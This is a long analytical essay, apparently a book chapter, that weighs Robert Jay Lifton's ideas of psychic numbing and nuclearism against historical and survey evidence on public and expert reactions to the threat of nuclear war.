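Lifton made most of this extension in two paragraphs of the last chapter of *Death in Life*, which Goodman's review reprints. He began by saying that he had needed some "selective numbing" to carry out the interviews, as surgeons and rescue workers do in their work. He then warned that professional detachment could go badly wrong, as it had for Nazi doctors who concentrated on their technical skill to avoid feeling anything about their victims. He saw a less direct form of numbing in the people who created, tested and planned to use nuclear weapons. He argued that their technical work and political convictions kept them from taking in emotionally what the weapons do.

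In the next paragraph he wrote about "universal psychic numbing." His evidence was that several people who heard him lecture on Hiroshima told him afterwards they resented the next speakers for discussing more ordinary concerns. He thought his talk had briefly broken through their numbness. But people who had simply never heard the details might have reacted the same way.

Lifton (1970) asked whether people in general had become prone to the survivor's death imprint, guilt and numbing. By 1976, according to the Kirkus review of *The Life of the Self*, he was using "survivor" to describe a psychic condition that the century's mass killings had passed on to everyone.

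The cause of the numbing became weaker each time Lifton extended the concept to a new group. Hiroshima survivors were surrounded by the dead and dying, surgeons had a patient on the table, weapons designers had calculations and test results, and the general public had newspapers. These groups have in common only that they showed less feeling than Lifton thought the situation called for.

Goodman suggested that Lifton had cause and effect reversed. He wrote that a researcher chooses such work because he is already numb, rather than becoming numb in order to do it. Weapons laboratories may likewise have attracted people who were not easily upset, or who sincerely believed that their weapons prevented war. One could test this by measuring recruits' reactions to images of bombing before they joined and again some years later. If Lifton was right, the reactions should have weakened.

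Lifton's definition also made it easier to extend the term from survivors to the general public. In a 2022 conversation about the war in Ukraine, Carroll and Lifton discussed numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel." That wording covers both a man who cannot weep for his dead family and a commuter who would rather not think about missiles on the way to work. The commuter's disinclination is very different from a lost capacity, and most people are disinclined to think about most unpleasant things.

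### Four mechanisms under one name

Lifton used numbing to cover at least four ways in which people might know about nuclear weapons without seeming to feel much about them.

Lifton took the idea that numbing protects people from overwhelming feeling directly from the Hiroshima survivors. In this account, the feeling is present, or would be if the mind did not shut it out as unbearable.

People may also have no image that fits the event. In a passage on Hiroshima reproduced on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, Lifton calls the usual metaphors, such as Pandora's box and the genie let out of its bottle, inadequate and asks for new myths. Someone who cannot picture a million deaths never forms a feeling about them, and so has no feeling to shut out.

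Official secrecy and technical language can also distance people from the subject. Lifton (1987), in *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, describes a panel that the American government convened in 1956 to ask whether the public would support policies that risked nuclear war. The panel thought that stressing annihilation would make people want to avoid such a war "no matter what the cost." It recommended calm local discussions with fewer images of disaster. The panel's advice is good evidence of what officials wanted, but it does not explain why the public was calm. The panel thought Americans were too ready to believe "wild exaggerations," which does not describe a numb public, and the government did little with its advice. Lifton believed that people would have become numb even without official encouragement.

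Finally, people can lead a kind of double life, knowing that a war could kill them tomorrow while still making plans for next year. In 1970 Lifton told Frank Rich, in *After 25 Years, Bomb Awaits*, that people had adjusted to the bomb and were "learning to live with it." But people can do this without any loss of feeling. A woman can be frightened whenever she thinks about the bomb and still go to work, because the rent is due and staying home would not make war less likely. People live with the certainty of their own deaths in much the same way.

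These mechanisms call for different remedies, and two of the remedies conflict. A more horrifying account of nuclear war should make people who have shut down to protect themselves shut down further, but it may be what people who lack images of the war need. Where secrecy is the cause, people need plain information, and those leading a double life need something useful to do. Lifton recommended enough fear to make people act but not enough to overwhelm them, which is sensible but does not help a campaigner decide whether to show pictures of burned bodies.

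### Telling numbing from indifference

When a survivor is numb, the cause is known and the numbness comes with other symptoms. *War Begets War*, an interview in *Daedalus* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), describes how numbing in PTSD alternates with anxiety and can occur alongside flashbacks. Lifton inferred numbing in the general public mainly from calm, but people may also be calm because they do not care or because they think a nuclear war is unlikely.

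Some of Lifton's statements make psychic numbing almost impossible to disprove. He told Rich in 1970 that people were less conscious of the danger than ten years before but still perceived it at "a preconscious or unconscious level." In 2022 he said that complacency about nuclear weapons "is never as great as it may appear." On this view, frightened people have broken through their numbness and calm people are still numb, so every reaction confirms the theory. Goodman noticed and accepted the same pattern in the Hiroshima interviews, where the analyst could treat both mentioning a subject and avoiding it as evidence. This reasoning is harder to accept when applied to the public, partly because it lets campaigners dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as numb.

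Other writers used the concept even more loosely. The essay *Mythology and Nuclear Strategy* calls numbing the "obvious" reason so few Americans knew terms like "counterforce," which means aiming at an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. But this ignorance need not come from suppressed fear, since most people are just as vague about the vocabulary of central banking.

In the late 1950s, Zwigenberg recounts, the World Health Organization surveyed psychiatrists in eight countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain about nuclear anxiety, expecting to uncover "a hidden reservoir" of it. The results were "surprisingly blank," with the psychiatrists reporting that their patients did not mention nuclear energy at all. This counts somewhat against the idea that dread of the atom lay just below the surface. It is not decisive, because the survey covered only what patients said aloud, and a defender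 of numbing could reply that numb people would say nothing. But the defender would then have to name some other observation that could show the patients were not numb.

Several observations could do so if researchers stated their predictions in advance. The researchers would ask people how likely they thought nuclear war was, then observe their responses to a vivid account of a bombing and to news that the danger had grown.

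| Reason for calm | Estimated chance of war | Response to a vivid account of a bombing | Response to news of greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbing | Substantial | Avoids it, or shows physical signs of distress but reports little feeling | Little change, or further withdrawal |
| Indifference | Any | Little distress and no effort to avoid it | Little change |
| War seems unlikely | Low | Distress, openly reported | Worry rises along with the estimate |

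Avoidance is the most useful sign of numbing, because an indifferent person has no reason to avoid the subject. Kubo similarly told Lifton that the survivors were calm in ordinary conversation but very anxious when something reminded them of the bombing. Neither indifference nor a low estimate of the danger would explain this pattern. Lifton had no similar evidence for the general public.

The public's response to the Cuban missile crisis fits the last row of the table better than the first. In the two Illinois communities described earlier, the share of residents who had recently thought about the bomb or fallout more than doubled when war suddenly seemed close. If most of them had been protecting themselves from unbearable feelings, many should have avoided the subject then. Lifton said that people can quickly recover their awareness of the danger. But if numbing disappears whenever the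 danger becomes obvious, it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary judgment that the danger is usually small. This does not rule out numbing in some people, and survey researchers later looked for it more directly.

### Lifton's last statements

Lifton gave the *Daedalus* interview on September 4, 2024, and died exactly a year later, shortly before it was published. Neta Crawford, one of the interviewers, observed that he had always treated the individual as a metaphor for society. He replied that he had mostly interviewed individuals and looked for shared themes, "which can then identify the collective."

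Zwigenberg objects to a stronger version of this reasoning, in which scholars diagnose whole nations with trauma. He argues that a society is not an organism and that its collective memory does not work like a person's. Lifton's method is more careful because he began with individual survivors of one bombing, whose shared experience could give them common themes. The American public had not shared the experience of being bombed, so themes found among the survivors cannot be assumed to apply to it.

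In the interview, Lifton defined numbing as "the inability or disinclination to feel" and discussed it only as a symptom of PTSD, which was close to his original use of the term. When Matthew Evangelista, the other interviewer, asked why people now neglected the nuclear danger, Lifton did not mention numbing. He said that people seemed to experience apocalyptic dangers together, and that people in a study he had done with Charles Strozier often brought up climate change and nuclear weapons in the same sentence. He also complained that much of the conversation about nuclear weapons had been about deterrence.

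## Nuclearism: faith in the weapons as protection and salvation

Numbing might explain why people did nothing about nuclear weapons, but not why some people seemed devoted to them. Lifton called this devotion nuclearism. In *The Broken Connection* (1979), he defined it as a passionate embrace of the weapons as a solution to the fear of death, and he called it a secular religion with a technological god. *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), written with the international lawyer Richard Falk, broadened the definition to include political and military dependence on the weapons for security.

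The broader definition covers far more people, because few Americans worshipped the bomb but anyone who supported deterrence depended on it, often reluctantly. Lifton kept using both senses. *Illusions of the Second Nuclear Age* (Lifton, 2001) describes "a near-worship" of the weapons, while in his last interview (Lifton and Crawford, 2025) he mentioned only "an embrace of nuclear weapons to solve human problems."

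### How terror was supposed to become trust

Lifton thought that people cope with death by feeling that something of themselves will continue, such as through their children or their work. A war that killed everyone would destroy that hope. In a review of *Indefensible Weapons*, the Jesuit John Connery (1983) pointed out that living on in this way was not the Christian idea of immortality, but agreed that the prospect of extinction would affect people profoundly.

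Lifton (1999), in *The Age of 'Trickle-Down Nuclearism' Is Almost Upon Us*, describes how terror of the weapons turns into awe, and awe into a wish to share their power. Because the weapons can destroy the world, they also seem able to prevent its destruction, which makes them "godlike." People who rely on that power no longer have to feel helpless before it. This relief makes the reliance hard to give up, even though, as Connery summarizes the paradox, they are seeking security in more and more of the weapons that took it away.

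In 1987 Lifton added an explanation of how strategists could plan mass killing without feeling guilty. He proposed that they developed a "nuclear weapons self" that treated loyalty to the weapons as a moral duty and was partly separate from the self they had at home. He had arrived at this idea by studying Nazi doctors, though he said he was not equating the two groups.

If the mechanism works as Lifton described it, the people most attached to the weapons should once have been among the most frightened of them. He did not measure either feeling, but relied mainly on what people had said about the bomb and how they had behaved.

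### Religious language at the first test

People used plenty of religious language about the first nuclear test, held in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Its code name was Trinity. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, later said he was not sure why he had chosen the name, but Los Alamos National Laboratory traces it to his love of John Donne's poetry. Wojcik (1997), in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era*, notes that many accounts compared the explosion to the creation of the world or the Second Coming. He also writes that Oppenheimer "supposedly" thought of a line from the Hindu Bhagavad Gita, "I am become Death."

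A better source is *The Test*, the report that General Groves, who ran the bomb project, sent to the secretary of war. In it, his deputy, Thomas Farrell, wrote that most people in the control shelter were "praying harder than they had ever prayed before." Farrell said the roar made them feel it was blasphemous for "puny things" to tamper with the forces of the Almighty. The physicist Ernest Lawrence, watching from 27 miles away, heard a murmuring "bordering on reverence."

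This is good evidence of awe but poor evidence of faith in the bomb. Before the explosion, the people in the shelter prayed for several years of work to succeed. Farrell's worry about blasphemy implies that he thought the power belonged to God, which is nearly the opposite of worshipping the weapon. Other reactions were not religious. The chemist George Kistiakowsky threw his arms around Oppenheimer and shouted with glee. Groves thought of Blondin crossing Niagara Falls on a tightrope, and told the secretary that he no longer considered the Pentagon a safe shelter.

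Wojcik shows that people who thought the bomb would doom humanity used the same apocalyptic vocabulary as people who trusted it. Someone's use of that vocabulary therefore does not show whether they trusted the weapons or dreaded them.

### Teller, Oppenheimer and Taylor

Lifton's main example of a believer was Edward Teller, the Hungarian-born physicist who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and helped found the Livermore weapons laboratory in California in 1952. Teller opposed the 1963 test ban and later promoted the missile defense plan that Reagan announced in 1983. According to *The Counterculture’s New Mind*, a hostile *First Things* review of *The Genocidal Mentality* by Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen, the book treats Teller as the prototype of someone who sees the bomb as a quasi-religious salvation.

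Teller does seem to have been frightened first. In July 1945 he wrote to the physicist Leo Szilard that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience. But he also had political reasons for wanting the hydrogen bomb, having left Germany after Hitler came to power and with his mother and sister living under communist rule in Hungary. A skeptical summary of Lifton and Markusen's book, *The genocidal mentality*, argues that politics was probably the most important motive of weapons professionals, who first wanted to beat Germany to the atomic bomb and then feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb. That fear was reasonable, since Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did.

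Teller's interest in peaceful explosions is better evidence for Lifton's argument. In the late 1950s he promoted a plan to dig a harbor in Alaska with hydrogen bombs. The harbor was not needed to deter the Soviet Union, and there was little commercial demand for it. Teller seems to have wanted the bomb to be good for something besides war, although as a laboratory director he also had ordinary reasons to look for new customers.

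In an interview reprinted in *Robert Jay Lifton On Nuclearism and Oppenheimerism* (Mitchell, 2023), Lifton traces an early form of nuclearism to Oppenheimer's wartime conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The two men hoped that a weapon so destructive would prevent all future wars. Oppenheimer later opposed the hydrogen bomb, but Lifton thinks he never quite gave up that hope. He opposed the bomb in 1949 partly because nobody knew how to build one, and he called the design that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found in 1951 "technically sweet." He also favored smaller nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield. His changes of mind seem to reflect judgments about particular weapons more than a loss of faith in nuclear weapons.

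Theodore Taylor, who designed bombs at Los Alamos, sounded more like a convert. He recalled sitting in the Pentagon one evening in 1950, just after his daughter's birth, with aerial photographs of Moscow. He put the point of a compass on Red Square, drew circles to show the damage from a large bomb, and was disappointed that none of them took in the whole city. Taylor later campaigned against nuclear weapons and compared his old work to an addiction. But he gave this account after he had turned against the work, and he mostly remembered how exciting it was and did not say that the bombs had made him feel safe.

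### Why more weapons still felt like strength

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank explained the arms race without assuming that anyone worshipped the weapons. For most of history, a country with more weapons looked stronger and was stronger. Frank argued that nuclear weapons broke this connection. Once a country can destroy its enemy, more warheads add little to its real strength, but they encourage the enemy to build more and create more opportunities for accidents. Leaders on both sides still treat the larger stockpile as the stronger one because that was true of earlier weapons.

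According to Pentagon estimates from McNamara's time, 400 one-megaton warheads landing on the Soviet Union would destroy 76 percent of its industry, and doubling the number to 800 would raise that to only 77 percent. The United States had about 30,000 warheads of all sizes.

Some of the excess was insurance against a surprise attack. Falk suggested that ten or so weapons would be enough for defense, which Connery reasonably called simplistic. A force that small might tempt an enemy to strike first. Frank's argument is convincing about the tens of thousands of warheads at the peak, but it does not establish how many were too many. Caring about appearances also made some sense. If allies and enemies judged strength by counting warheads, a president who stopped building them could lose influence even if his country was no less safe.

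### Cohn among the defense intellectuals

Carol Cohn wanted to know how people could discuss nuclear war calmly all day. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop taught by defense intellectuals, the civilian experts who worked out nuclear strategy and moved between universities and government. She then stayed at their center for a year, attending lectures and interviewing graduate students. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) reports that she found many of these experts charming, humorous and decent.

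Their language obscured the victims. They called dead civilians "collateral damage," and a "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Much of the slang was sexual, and some was cozy. Submarine crews called their missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm," and an officer showing the group around a submarine invited them to put a hand through a hole and "pat the missile."

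The strategists' habit of calling themselves "the nuclear priesthood" gives Lifton's theory some support. Cohn suggests, however, that patting the missile, as people pat a dog, made it seem small and harmless. This might well relieve fear, but by making the weapon less godlike. The strategists were not especially reverent either. They laughed at Reagan for naming the MX missile "the Peacekeeper," and a former Pentagon target analyst called the arms race "a pissing contest" to explain why he thought plans for a limited nuclear war were ridiculous.

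Cohn warns against reading individuals' motives from their imagery, which came from the wider culture. She was more interested in how the language affected the people who used it, and her best evidence is its effect on her. As she became fluent, she enjoyed the conversations more, feared nuclear war less, and found it hard to raise her original concerns in the experts' terms. She had not come to believe in the bomb, but she had learned a way of talking that rarely mentioned its victims. *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version of the essay, describes how thinking in this language shifts attention from the survival of people to the survival of weapons.

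### Gusterson at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had been an antinuclear activist in San Francisco and for years had expected to die in a nuclear war. Then he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, the scientist impressed him so much that three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore to study the laboratory. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) puts his stay at two and a half years. He could not follow the scientists into their secret work, so he went to their churches and joined their sports teams and singles' group.

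Gusterson told the physician and antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in a 2008 interview that he had expected to find conservative Republicans, but many of the scientists were Democrats and some had protested against the Vietnam War. About three quarters were active Christians, most of them from moderate denominations. One scientist said he could never work on conventional weapons because it would be immoral, but he was comfortable with nuclear weapons because he was sure nobody would ever use them. Gusterson also met a few evangelicals who thought their bombs would help carry out God's plan to end the world. They come closest to literal faith in the weapons, but unlike the believers Lifton described, they expected the bombs to be used rather than to keep the peace.

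Lifton thought that people who were certain nobody would use the weapons were in a form of denial. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson objects that this view assumes that terror is the natural response to nuclear weapons, so anyone who is not terrified must be hiding something. He argues that people, protesters as much as weapons scientists, learn what to feel about the bomb from those around them. The University of California Press page for the book describes the scientists as having "disciplined emotions."

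Much of the training came through nuclear tests. Young designers worked as apprentices until they got a test of their own. They competed to have their ideas approved, and in the last weeks before a test they might work 80 hours a week and sleep on cots in their offices. In Nevada, a crew lowered the device into a deep hole. The designers watched the needles on their instruments jump when it exploded. Within hours the ground usually collapsed into a crater, which some designers liked to revisit. Gusterson interprets the tests as initiation rituals. Each success let the participants experience control over the bomb, which helped them trust that the country could control its arsenal.

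That trust went well beyond the evidence. A test shows whether a bomb explodes as its designer predicted, but not whether a president will stay calm in a crisis. Caldicott also got Gusterson to concede a good deal to Lifton's side. He said the scientists had a "stunted imagination" about politics and assumed the international system would stay as it was. They often spoke of births and avoided speaking of death, which he agreed one could see as a form of denial.

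Still, Gusterson's account of training explains the scientists' calm better than denial does. The scientists knew what their weapons would do to a city, and they were calm because of how they believed governments would behave. Cohn and Gusterson also became less afraid after spending time with the experts, and it seems unlikely that both had begun suppressing an unbearable terror. The scientists may still have been wrong, since people can learn to be too calm as well as too frightened.

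### Deterrence as a reasoned judgment

A person can detest nuclear weapons and still conclude that their country needs them. The Soviet Union had the weapons and was unlikely to give them all up. If it alone had them, it could threaten anyone, so the United States needed enough to retaliate. Any step in this argument might be wrong, but none depends on awe or a fear of death. The American Catholic bishops reasoned roughly this way in 1983, when they condemned attacks on cities but accepted deterrence as a temporary measure on the way to disarmament.

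A reviewer in First Things accuses Lifton and Markusen of a "psychological ad hominem argument" against people who held such views. Lifton and Markusen wanted people to identify with the human species, and wrote that strong opposition to this idea probably came from fear. This treats disagreement as a symptom, much as the theory of numbing treated calm as one. The reviewer also objects that their comparison of nuclear strategists with Nazi doctors ignores intentions, since the doctors took part in a regime's crimes while the strategists were trying to deter a regime.

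In 1987 Lifton wrote that people cling to the weapons for strength, protection and threat, "whatever the evidence that they do only the last." But if the threat kept the Soviet Union from attacking, it also protected people. Studying the psychology of American strategists cannot settle whether it did, because that depends on Soviet intentions and the risk of accidents. Glynn, in *Anti-nuclear fantasies*, a critique of *Indefensible Weapons*, points out that the political approach had so far prevented the weapons' use. That is some evidence for deterrence, though a few decades without a nuclear war could also have been luck.

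Critics now call hopes for AI a faith, but the word describes how people hold a belief and leaves open whether it is true. The label fits best where people kept believing in the weapons against the evidence or wanted them for purposes unrelated to security, such as Teller's harbor. Lifton also listed illusions that he thought went with nuclearism, including that a nuclear war would stay limited, that shelters would save people and that the country would recover. People could support deterrence without believing any of this. Eisenhower, for example, based American defense on the threat of nuclear retaliation despite his private doubts about what would be left afterwards.

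## What adults believed, felt and did about nuclear war

Most people had no part in designing nuclear weapons or planning their use, but had to live with the danger. The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) was astonished that hundreds of millions of people acknowledged a threat to their existence and did nothing about it. He considered this "peculiar failure of response" an important part of the nuclear predicament.

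Fiske's 1986 review is the best check on whether Schell had the facts right. It covers 50-odd studies, mostly surveys of American adults, and Fiske sorted the results into beliefs, feelings and actions. These are roughly consistent on most subjects, but they were not on nuclear war. Many of the studies were unpublished manuscripts or convention papers, so the general pattern is more reliable than the details.

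### What people expected

The typical adult in Fiske's review thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely in the next ten years, but opinion was divided. In Gallup's 1983 figures, about a quarter of Americans called such a war very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest called it very likely or had no opinion. In local surveys, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put the chance at one in two.

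Adults pictured nuclear war as total destruction, but only vaguely. "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," one person told the Pittsburgh interviewers. Their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete, and more about ruined buildings and barren land than about people. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human suffering. Fiske concedes that the answers may have been short partly because the interviews were done by telephone. Even so, the descriptions are decent evidence for one of the mechanisms that Lifton grouped under numbing, the lack of any mental image that fits the event.

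People became much more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. In the 1950s about 40 percent rated their own chances as poor, and by the early 1980s about 70 percent did. People in the early 1950s still talked about life after an attack, with its food shortages and broken-down transport, and 68 percent thought the military could at least prevent heavy damage. Fiske suggests that people grew more pessimistic because they had come to think the Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that no nuclear war could stay limited. Hydrogen bombs and missiles seem at least as good a reason. Civil defense officials had tried hardest to convince people that a prepared family could survive, and that belief had lost the most ground.

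### What they felt and did

When interviewers asked how they felt about nuclear war, people named fear, terror, worry and sadness, but most of them seldom thought about it. These results are compatible, because people can feel strongly about something they rarely think about. Women sometimes reported more anxiety than men, and students reported more than their parents, though Fiske suspects that some of these differences arose because women and students were more willing to admit to worrying.

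People's views on policy were clearer. About 77 percent supported a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Support hardly varied with sex, age, income or education. Few people wanted the United States to freeze alone. Most supporters of the freeze took no action for it, such as writing to Congress, giving money to antinuclear groups or even signing petitions.

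Even the Cuban missile crisis led few people to act. Smith reports that interviewers asked 547 residents of the two Illinois communities whether they had done anything, or avoided doing anything, because of Cuba. Only 11.5 percent had, and 4 percent had done something for their safety.

Some people may have responded to the threat of nuclear war by saving less, which pollsters did not usually ask about. In telephone surveys from 1990, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money, even after allowing for income and other differences. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* found a similar pattern across twenty developed countries in the early 1980s. Where 10 percent more of the population thought a world war likely, the private saving rate was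 4.1 percentage points lower. That is a large effect from only twenty countries, so something else may have made people both gloomy and reluctant to save. But the telephone surveys found a similar relationship among individuals, which suggests that at least some people meant what they told pollsters about the risk.

### One chance in three

Combining people's beliefs about the likelihood of war and their own survival gives a startling number. Take the Pittsburgh average of one chance in three, and assume that a person had a 90 percent chance of dying if war came:

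1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30

The result is a 30 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, or 45 percent if we use the Chicago estimate. Gallup's 70 percent cannot replace the assumed 90 because it is the share of people who rated their chances of survival as poor, not a probability of death. It would be the same whether those people thought they were certain to die or had a one in five chance of living.

Fiske compares the public to a friend of hers with cancer, who had about a one-third chance of dying. The friend did not worry often, joined no organizations and went on with her normal life. When she imagined her death, she talked more about missing the city than about missing people. Some acquaintances called her brave, and others said she was denying reality. Fiske argues that the average American responded to the threat of nuclear war in much the same way and might deserve the same benefit of the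 doubt. But she says most people would be considerably upset by a diagnosis with such odds, so the comparison does not make the public's calm look entirely normal.

The cancer was more pressing than the similar odds suggest. If the friend faced her risk over five years, it was about 8 percent a year, while a 30 percent risk spread over forty years of remaining life is a little under 1 percent a year. A person could reasonably worry more about the cancer.

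The average of one in three also doesn't show that each respondent had a 30 percent chance of death in mind. The average would have been the same if a third of the Pittsburgh sample had been certain of war and everyone else certain of peace, and then two thirds of the people would have had no fear to explain. The real answers were surely less extreme.

### Was the public numb?

*Scared stiff* (1986), a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article written for peace activists, argues by elimination that people had numbed themselves to the nuclear threat. It reasons that Americans were not apathetic, because polls showed they knew how terrible a nuclear war would be, and not terrified, because adults admitted to little fear. Since constant fear would be rational but unbearable, it concludes that people must have been working at not feeling it. This overlooks several other possibilities, including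 that people thought war unlikely or saw nothing they could do. Fiske warns that researchers, who worry about nuclear war professionally, easily assume that everyone else shares their alarm and must be suppressing it.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1986), in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, offered a better argument. Adolescents reported more worry than adults, and he thought it unlikely that adults had discovered the world was safer than they had once believed. He concluded that some active process, probably a form of denial, had reduced their worry. But the surveys compared teenagers with adults rather than following the same people as they aged. Adults had also lived through the crises over Berlin and Cuba without a war, which gave them some reason to worry less.

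Smith's Illinois data allow a rough test for one sign of numbing, which is physical distress in people who report little feeling. Interviewers asked about eight psychosomatic symptoms in the spring of 1962 and again during the missile crisis. Four became more common and four less common, mostly by small amounts, though people did report drinking more. The share who had been thinking about death fell from 37 to 29 percent. People were also thinking less about money and health, probably because they were preoccupied with Cuba, so the drop in thoughts about death is weak evidence of numbing.

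Questionnaires designed to detect denial also found little evidence of it. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, found none among 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden, although people in denial may not report it on a questionnaire. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a California dissertation based on 116 adults, is more informative because it measured both distress and how people coped. Those who tried to escape or avoid the subject knew they were frightened and reported more distress, the opposite of what the researcher expected and of what numbing predicts. People who distanced themselves from the threat reported less distress, but that could mean either that distancing worked or that they had not cared much to begin with.

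None of this rules out numbing in some people. Therapists reported deep nuclear fears in some patients, but their patients were not typical of the public, and the national surveys did not probe deeply. Fiske noted that settling the question would require in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which apparently nobody had done.

Psychologists now also use "psychic numbing" to mean something easier to measure, that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which this numbing increased support for nuclear strikes. The finding is relevant to how a war might start, but a person can be numb to the deaths of a million strangers and still worry about their own death.

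### Different reasons for calm

No single explanation may ever have fitted everyone's response to nuclear war. In an unpublished 1985 manuscript summarized by Fiske, Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University found that people took distinct stances toward nuclear war, each with its own emotional pattern.

| Stance | Belief | Reported feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticists | Human goodness will prevent nuclear war | Little worry or anxiety, and little thought about it |
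| Hedonists | War is likely, so enjoy life now | Strong personal impact, but only moderate worry |
| Altruistic fatalists | War is quite possible and nobody can prevent it, so do good in the meantime | Little personal impact or anxiety |
| Deterrentists | War is moderately likely | Some worry and anxiety |
| Disarmists | Not summarized beyond the name | The most thought, worry and anxiety |

The romanticists and the fatalists were both calm, but for nearly opposite reasons. Romanticists would have worried only if they had become less hopeful about human nature, while fatalists already thought war quite possible but saw no use in worrying about it. A survey that averaged the two groups would have shown a calm public but not the reasons for the calm. The evidence was preliminary, and it shows the variety of reasons better than it shows how common each one was.

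Many people may also have done as little about nuclear war as they did about any political issue. Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, concludes that seen this way the gap between horrific beliefs and inaction is "not at all surprising," since most citizens give politics little attention and rarely do more than vote. The political scientist Thomas Graham (1989) reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys in *The Politics of Failure*, with compatible results. Almost everyone had heard of the main nuclear issues, but few knew any details, and only 25 to 40 percent of the public followed these issues closely. The rest followed them in short bursts.

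Ordinary inattention is the simplest explanation and probably accounts for much of the inaction. But Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, started from the observation that people clearly acted on their views about the environment but not on their views about the arms race. If people were simply inattentive to public affairs, they should have neglected both. A likely reason for the difference is that people could help the environment directly, for example by recycling their newspapers, but had no direct way to reduce nuclear arsenals.

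### Activists and survivalists

Small minorities did act, and their beliefs help explain why the majority did not. In a 1983 study, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, people who built shelters, stored food and planned their families' evacuation. Activists thought nuclear war could be prevented but not survived, while survivalists thought the reverse, so each group's activities made sense given its beliefs. In Fiske's account, the average citizen expected neither to prevent a war nor to survive one, and so had no obvious reason to protest or prepare.

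The activists and the survivalists both considered war relatively likely, but only the activists worried about it more than other people did. The survivalists said they were not worried. Perhaps their preparations had calmed them, much as Breznitz thought people buy insurance mainly to feel better today. Either way, they show that people can act without much fear. They also scored low on personal control and held historical forces responsible for nuclear war, but their belief that a shelter would work seems to have been enough for them to prepare.

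The activists blamed governments for the danger but thought that citizens could reduce it and, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reports, that they had a moral obligation to try. Few other people thought they had much influence. In small samples reported by Bosch and Adams, 29 percent of respondents in Finland in 1984 and 33 percent at Wesleyan University in Connecticut in 1985 thought that they personally could do something about nuclear war.

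*Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War* (Fuld and Nevin, 1988) uses decision theory to explain why this matters. However bad an outcome is, a person has no reason to act if acting won't change it. To take invented numbers, suppose a million activists together could lower the chance of nuclear war by three percentage points. Each one's share is three chances in a hundred million. Few people would give up their evenings for that much extra personal safety. But if the war would kill 200 million people, the same share would save six lives on average, which matters a great deal to someone who feels responsible for strangers. This fits Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr's finding that moral responsibility distinguished peace activists from other people. The belief that particular tactics would work also distinguished them, but a general belief in collective control did not.

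Breznitz saw the thought that "it wouldn't change anything" as a form of denial, in which people give up responsibility for a danger they can no longer dismiss. But someone who says this accepts that the danger is real, and may be right that they have little influence over it. Fiske argued that inaction was not irrational if people judged their influence correctly, and added that nobody really knew whether citizens' actions would help prevent a war.

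People's belief that they could do nothing about nuclear war explains their inaction better than it explains their calm, because feeling powerless might well make a deadly threat more frightening, as the usual idea of dread implies. But in the California dissertation, distress was higher among people who thought citizens' efforts could work and lower among those who trusted political leaders. Possibly people stop dwelling on dangers they cannot affect, or leave them to someone who seems competent.

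How often people thought about nuclear war also affected whether they acted, but it was not enough by itself. Activists thought about it for several minutes a day, far more than most people did. Most of the Illinois residents thought about the bomb during the missile crisis, but few took precautions. Most people were not inclined to act, and according to Fiske, salience strengthens whatever inclination people already have.

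### Cause and effect

Most of these studies questioned each person only once, so they cannot show what made someone an activist. A woman might join a peace group because she believes protest works, or she might come to believe it after joining because other members say so. Worry could also be either a cause or a result of activism, since people who regularly plan demonstrations against nuclear war will think about it more often.

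Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, compared 34 activists in East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 other people, most of them students in a course on social movements. The activists were about nine years older on average and had two more years of education. They scored higher on efficacy, but activism correlated less strongly with efficacy (0.50) than with concern about nuclear war (0.73) or disagreement with the government's nuclear policy (0.74). The two groups did not differ in how depressed and helpless they felt. Her attitude scales also overlapped so much that a single factor accounted for 84 percent of what they had in common. Nobody can tell from data like these whether efficacy, concern or dislike of Reagan's policies led people to become activists.

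Experiments are better suited to the question because the researcher decides who receives which message. In *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, some participants received a message meant to frighten them, while others received one meant to inform them or make them feel more able to influence events. The frightening message increased activism among women but reduced it among men, which is some evidence for numbing after all. Men had scored higher than women on denial in the survey by Rabow and colleagues, and people who already avoid thinking about a subject might avoid it more when frightened. In the dissertation's statistical model, denial and people's sense of power over political events both directly predicted their intentions to act. Some of those who called protest pointless may also have been relieved to have a reason not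 to think about the war.

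## Studies of children's and teenagers' worry about nuclear war

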